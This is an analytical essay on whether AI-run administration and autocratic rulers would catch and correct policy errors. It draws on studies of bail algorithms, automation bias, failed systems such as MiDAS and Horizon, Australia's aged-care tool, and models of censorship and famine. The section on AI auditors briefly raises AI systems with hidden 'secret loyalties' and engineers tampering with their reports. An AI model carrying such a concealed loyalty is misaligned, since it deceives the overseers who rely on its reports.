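Officials often give very different answers to similar cases. "Refugee Roulette" (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that one judge in Miami's immigration court granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants, while another granted it to 88 per cent. At least one of them must have been wrong very often, and an applicant's life could depend on which judge heard the case. Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand estimated in 2013 that for about 23 per cent of applicants for US disability benefits, the decision depended on which examiner received the file.

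This kind of variation can also hide a rule error. Suppose software handles 1,000 applications a month in each district and normally refuses 10 per cent. A district's rate will usually vary by chance only between about 8 and 12 per cent, so a fault that raises it to 13 per cent stands out. Where officials decide, some offices may be stricter than others. If their refusal rates typically differ from the average by four points, a district at 13 per cent looks ordinary. Comparing the district with its own past figures would still reveal the rise, unless its staff had changed.

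Differences between officials are sometimes useful because they show what happens when an office handles cases differently. Software that treats everybody alike provides no such comparison, but engineers can create one by trying a new rule on a random tenth of cases first. This gives better evidence than accidental differences between offices.

The best-known comparison of officials with an algorithm is "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which examines bail decisions after arrests in New York City from 2008 to 2013. Judges there had to predict whether a defendant would come back for trial. The paper estimates that an algorithm could have cut missed court dates by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 42 per cent without more missed dates. These figures come from simulations, for which the researchers had to estimate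 how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

Later research looked at judges who received such predictions. In "Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans", Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges in Virginia often departed from the risk scores they saw at sentencing. The scores led to no detectable overall change in imprisonment or reoffending. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023), in "Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion", found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10 per cent did better.

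An agency that banned overrides would therefore make fewer mistakes at first, but it would also lose what the best tenth of its judges knew. It would do better to record every override, check which judges were right, and let those judges keep overriding.

### Conflicting goals and unusual cases

A bail algorithm predicts one outcome, whether the defendant will come back, and the result is known within months. Much of administration is less clear-cut. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that officials constantly choose between goals that have no common scale. One of their examples is an American relief agency of the 1930s that had to both stimulate the economy and help the unemployed. A program can maximise only what somebody has quantified, and nobody can calculate how much immediate relief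 should count against long-term recovery.

Farrell and Shalizi add that officials adjust a policy as they apply it. They quote the computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who observed that officials use unusual cases to refine their understanding of the policy. An algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned, perhaps with too much confidence. The clerk made a similar refinement when she saw that a blank entry from a mountain school did not mean what it meant elsewhere, so the rule changed slightly in her office before anyone in the ministry knew that it needed to.

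Part of the difficulty is that engineers usually train a model to do well on average. Suppose that 2 per cent of applicants have unusual circumstances. One model is right 99 per cent of the time for ordinary applicants and 60 per cent for unusual ones, so its overall accuracy is 98.2 per cent. A second model is right 98 per cent of the time for ordinary applicants and 90 per cent for unusual ones, or 97.8 per cent overall. An agency that compares only the overall figures will choose the first model, although it makes four times as many mistakes about unusual applicants.

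Jason Anastasopoulos, a professor of public administration interviewed by Gultasli in *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, calls this "automated majoritarianism". He also thinks bias in software is harder to correct than bias in people, since an agency can discipline or remove a prejudiced official but may have to replace a whole system and its supplier to fix biased software. This is a useful reply to Harari, because an engineer can update every copy in a split second only after someone has worked out what the update should change.

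People may also find it hard to explain what a rule has done to them. Farrell and Shalizi describe the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted wheat into a few broad grades. Grain elevator owners could buy good and poor wheat separately and mix them until the blend just reached a more valuable grade. Farmers felt cheated, but they struggled to campaign against a system that looked purely technical.

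The point about conflicting goals matters more for deciding what counts as an error than for finding one. A ruler can set the balance between goals himself, and many errors involve no conflict. For example, nobody wanted 6,000 pupils to lose their allowance. Some software can also recognise an unusual case, as a language model might when it reads a headmaster's letter. Farrell and Shalizi expect language models to connect facts scattered across filing cabinets in different offices. They also accept that officials can use their freedom for their own ends.

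Their argument about adjustment is stronger. When officials bend a rule, they produce evidence that the rule doesn't fit, even if they hide it. An automated office produces that evidence only if somebody has set up the software to report unusual cases instead of simply deciding them.

### Four systems that went wrong

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which compared people's claims with their employers' reports and, like Robodebt, sometimes averaged earnings. When a claim and a report differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, sometimes to an online account that the person no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within about ten days, the program could find them guilty of fraud without any official reading the file. The penalty was four times the disputed sum. The state later reviewed 22,427 fully automatic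 findings and reversed 93 per cent of them.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, people did more of the damage than software did. The tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare. Officials read the law as letting it demand the whole advance back if parents had broken any rule, even by missing a signature or a small payment, and the highest administrative court agreed with them until October 2019. From 2013 the authority also helped choose whom to check with a self-learning model that counted foreign nationality as a risk factor. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, many of whom fell deep into debt. In 2017 one of the authority's own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, wrote in a memo that it had acted unlawfully and should compensate parents, but her superiors did not act on it. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

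Britain's Post Office began using Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in 1999. Bugs made some branches appear short of money. The sub-postmasters who ran the branches had to make up the difference, and courts convicted more than 900 of them of crimes such as theft and false accounting. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Horizon kept detailed logs, but the Post Office often failed to obtain them from Fujitsu. Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. A complete log is therefore of little use to people who can't see it or can't tell who altered the accounts.

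| System | Kind of error | Who noticed first | Years until it stopped | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Rule error: averaged income | Government lawyers, before it began | More than 4 | Lawsuits by claimants |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Rule error: treated mismatches and silence as fraud | Claimants and their lawyers | Nearly 2 | A federal lawsuit and public criticism |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Rule error, mostly by people: small faults cost the whole benefit | Parents and their lawyers | Up to 14 | Journalists, members of parliament and a change of mind by the court |
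| Horizon, United Kingdom | Software faults that created false shortfalls | Sub-postmasters | About 15 for prosecutions, 20 for a court ruling | Outside investigators, then a group lawsuit |

People, not software, noticed the error in all four, usually long before the state acted, so better detection alone might not have helped much. Bullock and colleagues mention a field study of a model that correctly identified sham firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department responded slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings.

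The table can't show whether software or officials find errors sooner. It omits failures that nobody has detected and faults that engineers corrected on the first day. Errors that last for years are more likely to become scandals, which makes the delays look longer than they typically are. Many of the documents from which outsiders learn about failures come from lawsuits, so the table probably exaggerates how often courts end them. A fair comparison would need a complete list of errors under both systems, which no government has.

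### People who approve what the machine suggests

Governments often have a person approve or reject the software's decisions. This works only if the person is willing to disagree. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily automation bias. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

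Officials can be even more compliant. Software in Poland once sorted unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the digital rights group Panoptykon. The clerks may sometimes have been right to agree with the software. But if software gets 5 per cent of cases wrong and reviewers reject only a fifth of those, 4 per cent still go wrong, and the agency may believe that people have checked every case.

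Other studies found less deference. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about child abuse see a risk score for each family. For a time, a fault made the software display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in "A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop" (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than a human expert. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare scandal, which may have made them more careful.

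The Allegheny staff could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with the family's history. A reviewer who sees only the software's summary has little reason to disagree with it. A reviewer is therefore most useful when she has her own information about the case, enough time to consider it and no fear of disagreeing.

### Australia's aged-care algorithm

In November 2025 Australia introduced a system for funding older people's care at home that does not allow people to overrule its algorithm using their own information about a case. An assessor visits or calls an older person who needs help and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. The algorithm then decides how much funding the person gets. *Aged care single assessment system*, a report from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), describes the algorithm as rules-based, which means it is not a learning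 system.

In talking points released under freedom of information law, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) tells assessors that they must accept the automated result whenever they recommend ongoing home support. The legal rules do not allow anyone to recommend or approve a different level of support. Assessors can depart from the result only for residential care and for short-term programmes such as end-of-life care. The department monitors how often they use the override function and raises unexpected uses with the organisations that employ them.

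The journalist Lauren Liao notes that early guidance promised assessors an override, but the government removed it before the tool went live. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the government made this decision in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. The department defends the restriction on grounds of consistency, saying that people with similar needs should receive the same funding. Bullock and colleagues make the same argument from uniform treatment.

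The evidence that the algorithm is accurate enough to work without an override is limited and rests largely on a trial of about 22,000 assessments in 2023. A consulting firm reviewed the trial data for the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing and thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before it affected anyone's funding. The firm gave its opinion on the understanding that a person might still make the final decision, and it did not examine whether the system could work without one.

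The department also told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials had involved earlier versions of the tool. His office's report of 26 October 2026 found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). But the investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or measure how often people received wrong results.

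Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that health officials have acknowledged there was no audit of the algorithm that assesses older Australians for aged care, and no consultation on its final version. According to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, no study has measured how well its assessments predict the services people go on to need. The tool also combines 11 clinical tests, whose errors can add up.

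Older people can ask for a review within 28 days, and there had been 989 requests by June 2026, according to HelloCare (2026). How much a review can achieve is disputed. In The New Daily's *We said 'never again' after Robodebt*, the independent MP Kate Chaney writes that neither the department's reviewers nor the appeals tribunal can set a different level of funding. She writes that they can only order another assessment and have the system recalculate the funding. The department's talking points confirm the right to a review but do not settle this question. If Chaney is right, a new assessment could correct a wrong answer about someone's mobility, but it would repeat any fault in the formula.

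The ban on overrides also removes a source of information. If hundreds of assessors had overruled the tool for people with early dementia, the department would have had good reason to check how the algorithm scores dementia. The department has since let assessors reopen and amend assessments, which sector experts call a workaround, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. An assessor who is sure that the result is wrong may be tempted to change the answers until the algorithm gives the level the assessor thinks is right. The records would then show no disagreement, and an auditor who relied on them would find nothing wrong.

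Pressure from outside the department has already had some effect. The government plans to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithm is due in the first half of that year. The Ombudsman wants officials to be able to replace a clinically inappropriate result with their own decision. A Senate committee has also called for a change in the law to let assessors overrule the tool (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*).

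### Case errors and rule errors

Software is likely to find and repair most case errors sooner than officials do. It doesn't mistype a birth year or forget a step, and it can check every file overnight. It should largely prevent errors like those in Britain's pensions. Officials still do better with people whose circumstances the designers did not foresee, and with mistakes in the original data, because they can read a letter or visit a home.

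The outcome is much less predictable for rule errors. Suppose that in the allowance example officials take six months to get the rule corrected and meanwhile hold back 30 per cent of the wrongful stoppages. Families then miss

6,000 × 6 × 0.7 = 25,200 monthly payments.

An automated state with a monitor that compares decisions with the ground truth might correct the rule within a month, after families have missed 6,000 payments. If the monitor fails to catch the fault and the state takes two years to discover it, families miss 144,000. With these invented numbers, the automated state does better on average only if its monitor catches at least 86 per cent of such faults.

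Two years is not an especially pessimistic guess, since three of the four systems in the table ran for longer. We do not know how often a good monitor would succeed, because none of the four systems had a monitor that could stop it. Human Services went ahead with Robodebt despite its own check in 2014.

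## Whether a ruler would keep honest checks and act on them

Robodebt showed that a good check does not help if the people in charge ignore it. In a state without officials, the ruler is the only person in charge, and nobody below him can quietly apply the rule less strictly while he decides what to do.

### Why an informed ruler may leave a mistake alone

A ruler who weighs up whether to correct a policy will do it if

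*u* × *V* > *B* + *A*,

where *u* is how much the mistake raises his chance of losing power, *V* is what power is worth to him, *B* is what he gains from the policy as it stands, and *A* is what it costs him to admit the mistake and repair it. *B* is negative if the policy loses him money.

In the allowance example, suppose power is worth 10,000 to the ruler, the stopped payments save him 6, and the repair would cost him 4. Restoring the allowance would then cost him 10 in total, so he does it only if 6,000 angry families raise his chance of losing power by more than one in a thousand. He would correct a faulty rule that lost him 50 in taxes even if nobody complained.

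*B* is often positive for policies that harm the country. In Zimbabwe in the 2000s, the official exchange rate badly damaged the economy, but insiders could buy dollars at that rate and sell them on the street for many times as much. A ruler may also turn down a reform that would make him richer. If he shared power with business owners, they would feel safer and invest more, and he could tax the proceeds. But Egorov and Sonin point out that he can't control what they do next, and he may fear a "slippery slope" that ends with his removal.

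*A* includes the damage to the ruler's reputation. Guriev and Treisman (2015) argue in *How Modern Dictators Survive* that dictators stay in power more by convincing the public that they are competent than by force or ideology. A public correction is evidence against their competence, so rulers prefer to blame somebody else. In April 2003, for example, China dismissed its health minister and the mayor of Beijing after officials had concealed the spread of SARS. A ruler without officials has fewer people to blame, and blaming the software could reflect badly on him because he chose it. But he could have a fault corrected overnight without announcing it, so *A* may be very low for mistakes that aren't yet widely known.

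Sometimes the ruler is the one who is mistaken. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, promised Stalin rapid gains in Soviet harvests. Geneticists explained what was wrong with his ideas. The police arrested the most eminent of them, Nikolai Vavilov, in 1940, and he died in prison. In 1948 Stalin personally edited the speech in which Lysenko announced the party's support, and Soviet genetics did not recover until the mid-1960s. Stalin had plenty of accurate advice about genetics, but he used the false theory to decide which advisers to believe. He could have disbelieved an accurate AI adviser for the same reason.

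### Letting the press watch officials but not the ruler

Some rulers want honest reports about their subordinates, and they have to choose between a free press and a secret service to get them. *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2007; final version 2009) models this choice. It begins with Mikhail Gorbachev, who in 1985 could hardly reform the Soviet bureaucracy without freer speech, though freer speech threatened the party's rule.

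In the model, a policy succeeds only if the dictator chose the right one and officials worked hard on it. A competent dictator always chooses correctly, while an inept one only sometimes does. The dictator can see the country's total output but not who shirked, so he needs an informant. A secret service reports to him alone, but officials can bribe it to hide their failures. Free media outlets are too many and too competitive to agree on a cover-up, but they publish what they find. Once they report that a policy has failed, citizens infer that the dictator is inept. Citizens also know everybody else has read the same news, which makes it safer to revolt, so they overthrow him.

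Whether a dictator allows a free press depends on how much he values staying in power. Suppose that a free press would make officials' work worth 10 more to him but raise his chance of losing power by 10 percentage points. If power is worth 50 to him, his expected loss is 5, and he allows the press. If oil revenue raises the value of power to 200, his expected loss is 20, and he relies on the secret service instead. As this would predict, Egorov and colleagues found that media were less free in countries with more oil, especially in less democratic ones, and that oil made no difference in mature democracies. The pattern held when they compared each country with itself over time, though it can't show that dictators reason this way.

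Egorov and colleagues treat media freedom as all or nothing. *China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen 2014) shows that a regime may do better by allowing some investigative reporting on low-level officials and adjusting the amount to the level of public discontent. An earlier draft, *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship* (Lorentzen 2009), explains the mechanism in detail. Local officials may have a chance to be corrupt, and corruption makes their communities more likely to do badly. Censors let journalists report on communities that are doing badly until the number of reports reaches a limit. The government then punishes the officials whose communities appeared in the news.

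Suppose censors let the press report trouble in at most 12 per cent of communities. In a good year 8 per cent are doing badly, and the press reports them all. In a bad year 40 per cent are, and the press reports fewer than a third of them. Readers can tell that the censors have stepped in, so they know at least 12 per cent are in trouble, but not how many more. If the limit is low enough, too few readers expect a revolt to succeed for one to start. Officials still stay honest because the press might expose any of them.

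The model requires journalists to stick to local failures. Chinese reporters have worked under the injunction to "swat flies but not beat tigers", meaning that they may expose minor officials but not senior ones. After the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, journalists at national magazines asked why so many schools had collapsed, and the propaganda authorities eventually stopped the coverage. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, examined millions of posts from nearly 1,400 social media services and found that censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that might lead to collective action.

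This arrangement is poor at correcting the worst errors. In Lorentzen's model, once the government silences the press, it doesn't learn the true level of discontent either, so in a bad year it can't identify most of the failing places. It also learns little about faults in national policy, because reporters aren't allowed to discuss them.

Partial press freedom may also be harder to sustain now. Lorentzen finds that when more information escapes the censors, such as through the internet, a regime may respond by restricting the press more. *Social Media and Press Freedom* models a ruler who, without social media, can ignore a critical story in a small newspaper because few people read it. When social media can spread that story to everyone, he has to either free the press or suppress all criticism.

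### An auditor that reports only to the ruler

An AI auditor seems to avoid both the secret service's corruptibility and the danger of a free press, because it has no use for a bribe and can report to the ruler alone. In Lorentzen's bad year, the ruler would learn about all the failing communities, while citizens would still read about only 12 per cent of them. Citizens can't organise a revolt around a report they have never seen, so the ruler can let the auditor report honestly.

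This is the best argument for expecting an AI-run state to correct its own mistakes, and it probably holds for mistakes that go against the ruler's wishes. China has already tried something similar on its officials. An experimental system compared records from more than 150 government databases, according to Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* It helped catch 8,721 officials, although it ran in only 30 counties and cities, Stephen Chen reported in *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* (2019). Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the people it monitored.

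A ruler without officials would not meet that resistance. Beijing is still pursuing the idea. *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026) describes plans by the top anti-corruption body to use more AI. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports that investigators in Zhejiang province detained an administrator in January 2025 after AI flagged suspicious bids for public projects.

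These systems look for people who cheat the state. If software replaced the officials, there would be fewer such people, and more of the remaining errors would be in the ruler's own rules. Whether the auditor checked those rules would depend on its instructions. An auditor that searched for families who received too much allowance would not find the 6,000 who received nothing, and a ruler pleased with the savings might not think to ask about them.

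A ruler might also prefer not to have some findings in writing. If a report proving he had known about a deadly mistake for a year leaked, a rival could use it against him. The Australian department that never asked for the final version of its lawyers' opinion on Robodebt had much less to fear than a ruler would. He could also exempt the policies he cares about most from checks, and those may be the ones where a mistake does the most harm.

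The auditor would not be entirely private either. The engineers who maintain it could tamper with its reports, and Gunitsky, who developed the argument with Bruce Schneier, points out that the ruler couldn't judge their work. Forethought warns that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. An opponent who can't bribe the auditor could bribe an engineer instead, which is the problem Egorov and colleagues identified in secret services.

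Many autocracies would also have to rent their AI from abroad. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models. Gunitsky reports that the company complied by shutting them off for every customer until the end of the month. A ruler whose only auditor ran on one of those models would have had no auditor for several weeks.

A free press tells a ruler about his mistakes and also raises *u*, the political risk of ignoring them. Even a perfectly honest auditor would do only the first if it reported to him alone. If he gains from a mistaken policy, he can read the report and do nothing, and nobody else can act on a report they haven't seen. The auditor could warn him that people were close to revolt, which would give him a reason to act, but only while a revolt was possible.

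### What Sen found about famines

The economist Amartya Sen has argued since the early 1980s that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. A free press reports hunger early, and elections and an opposition put the government under strong pressure to act on the reports. Governments can usually prevent a famine if they try. It rarely threatens more than a tenth of a country's people, most of them poor, so by Sen's estimate replacing their lost incomes would take about 3 per cent of national income.

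India is his main example. A famine killed between two and three million people in Bengal in 1943, when Britain still ruled the country. India has had severe droughts since independence but no famine on that scale. In 1973, for example, the state of Maharashtra created about five million temporary jobs for people whose crops had failed.

Olivier Rubin's *Democracy and Famine* (2011) examined food crises under elected governments in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, and concluded that democracy had not reliably protected people. Defenders of Sen's claim can reply that these crises were too small to count as famines or that the democracies weren't functioning, but redefining the terms after each crisis would make the claim impossible to disprove. Alex de Waal has argued that elections prevent famine only where voters have made it a political issue. Sen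 and Jean Drèze stressed that democratic India tolerated chronic hunger that killed far more people over the years than a single famine would have.

The claim holds as a strong tendency, and it applies best to disasters that are sudden, visible and easy to blame on the government. It applies less well to chronic hunger, or to an error like Robodebt that harms a scattered minority in ways that are hard to photograph.

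Ireland's famine of the 1840s helps to separate the two halves of Sen's argument, information and pressure from voters. British newspapers reported the famine at length and Parliament debated it, yet about a million people died. The government had the information, but most of the people who were starving had no vote. Much like that government, a ruler with an honest private auditor would know about the harm without facing pressure from the people harmed.

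### How zero-Covid ended

China's reversal on Covid suggests that people can put pressure on a government without elections. For nearly three years, local officials enforced lockdowns, mass testing and quarantine under a policy of stopping every outbreak. In May 2022 the party's leaders told officials to fight against anyone who questioned the policy. Later that month the head of the World Health Organization called it unsustainable, and Chinese censors removed his remarks.

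On 24 November a fire killed ten people in an apartment building in Urumqi, and many Chinese believed that Covid barriers had trapped the victims. Protests spread to several cities within days. On 7 December the government announced what Anastasopoulos and Lian call the most sweeping easing of restrictions since the pandemic began. State media stopped describing a people's war against the virus and told people to look after themselves. The police detained some of the protesters.

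The order of events doesn't prove that the protests caused the change. The government had already relaxed some rules on 11 November, the virus was spreading faster than officials could trace it, and Anastasopoulos and Lian also point to economic and administrative strain. The protests probably hastened a change that the government would soon have had to make anyway.

The correction went badly. In late November only about 40 per cent of people over 80 had received a booster, and the government had no time to vaccinate the rest before the virus reached them. Hong Xiao and colleagues estimated in 2023 that there were about 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 or over in the following two months. If the government had been willing to discuss the policy in May, it could have spent the summer vaccinating people.

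### When enforcement needs fewer willing people

China relied on people to carry out zero-Covid. Early in the pandemic, nearly four million community workers checked on residents and guarded gates. Workers like these get tired, let neighbours through and sometimes agree with the protesters. If enough of them stop cooperating, the policy ends even if the ruler wants to continue it.

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that this dependence remains. AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but they still rely on coercion, and the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that Iran's government, for example, installed AI cameras to identify women without headscarves, but many women kept defying the rule. When millions protested in January 2026, the regime survived because armed men, including foreign militias,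 were willing to fire live ammunition, not because of its cameras. The death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

AI can weaken officials' check on a ruler even before it replaces any of them. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, observes that civil servants can resist abuses partly because politicians can't see everything they do. AI tools that combine scattered records make it easier to find and punish disloyal civil servants.

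If machines also did the enforcing, protest would threaten the ruler much less. Suppose a large protest about the allowance would raise his chance of losing power by two percentage points, mostly because soldiers might refuse to fire. He would restore the payments, since an increase of 0.1 percentage points is enough to make him do so. If automated forces cut the increase to 0.02 percentage points, he would leave the mistake in place, even though he knew just as much about it.

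A ruler would still correct errors that hurt him. He might repair the state's tax software and power stations very quickly but neglect mistakes that harm only people whose work and obedience he no longer needs. The oil-rich dictators that Egorov and colleagues studied are a rough precedent, since oil money arrives whether or not most citizens are productive. An economy run largely by AI could give a ruler the same kind of income. How many people he could safely ignore would depend on how much of the economy still relied on their work.

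### Who could switch off each safeguard

A ruler might set up several checks while he still wanted them, or inherit them from the government he overthrew. Some would be easier for him to remove later than others.

| Safeguard | What it can do | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI auditor | Tell the ruler about an error | The ruler, his engineers or a foreign supplier |
| Rival agencies | Expose each other's lies to the ruler | The ruler, by merging or purging them |
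| Outside auditors | Produce evidence that he can't edit | The ruler, by refusing them entry, or whoever pays them |
| Courts | Order a repair | The ruler, by replacing the judges or ignoring them |
| Published data | Let anyone check the state's claims | The ruler can stop new releases but can't recall old copies |

Dictators often set up rival security services to spy on one another, as Egorov and colleagues note of Mobutu in Zaire and Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines. Having several services makes it harder for officials to buy silence, but it costs more, takes longer and increases the risk of leaks. A ruler could likewise use AI auditors from different suppliers, but they would help only to the extent that their errors differed, and all of them would still report to him.

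Outside auditors are harder for a ruler to silence, though their own governments can still stop them. From 2008 the American embassy in Beijing published hourly readings from an air monitor on its roof, which often showed much worse pollution than the official reports did. In 2012 a Chinese official demanded that foreign embassies stop publishing such readings. The embassy continued, and that year Beijing's city government began to publish its own readings of the same fine particles. In March 2025 the US State Department stopped sharing the data from its embassies, citing a lack of funds.

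Published data also let citizens do some of the checking. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, argues that AI helps people organise and hold governments accountable, and makes it harder for autocrats to hide corruption. But few people can use the data to find a wrongly stopped allowance unless the state publishes its decisions in detail, which would expose families' private affairs. Those who find a mistake still need a way to make the ruler correct it.

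Courts can order a correction, and a ruler sometimes has reasons to tolerate them. Egypt created its Supreme Constitutional Court in 1979. Tamir Moustafa argues in *The Struggle for Constitutional Power* (2007) that President Anwar Sadat wanted to reassure investors who feared that the state would seize their property. But the court went well beyond protecting property, and its rulings on election law twice forced the government to dissolve parliament. Starting in 2001, President Hosni Mubarak appointed a new chief justice from outside the court and enlarged the bench, and the court became far more compliant.

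A ruler could bring law-following AI under his control more easily than he could a court, since he could retrain it without having to find new judges. Egypt's court stayed independent for about two decades, partly because the government needed investors who could take their money elsewhere. Families who have lost a child allowance cannot put that kind of pressure on a government.
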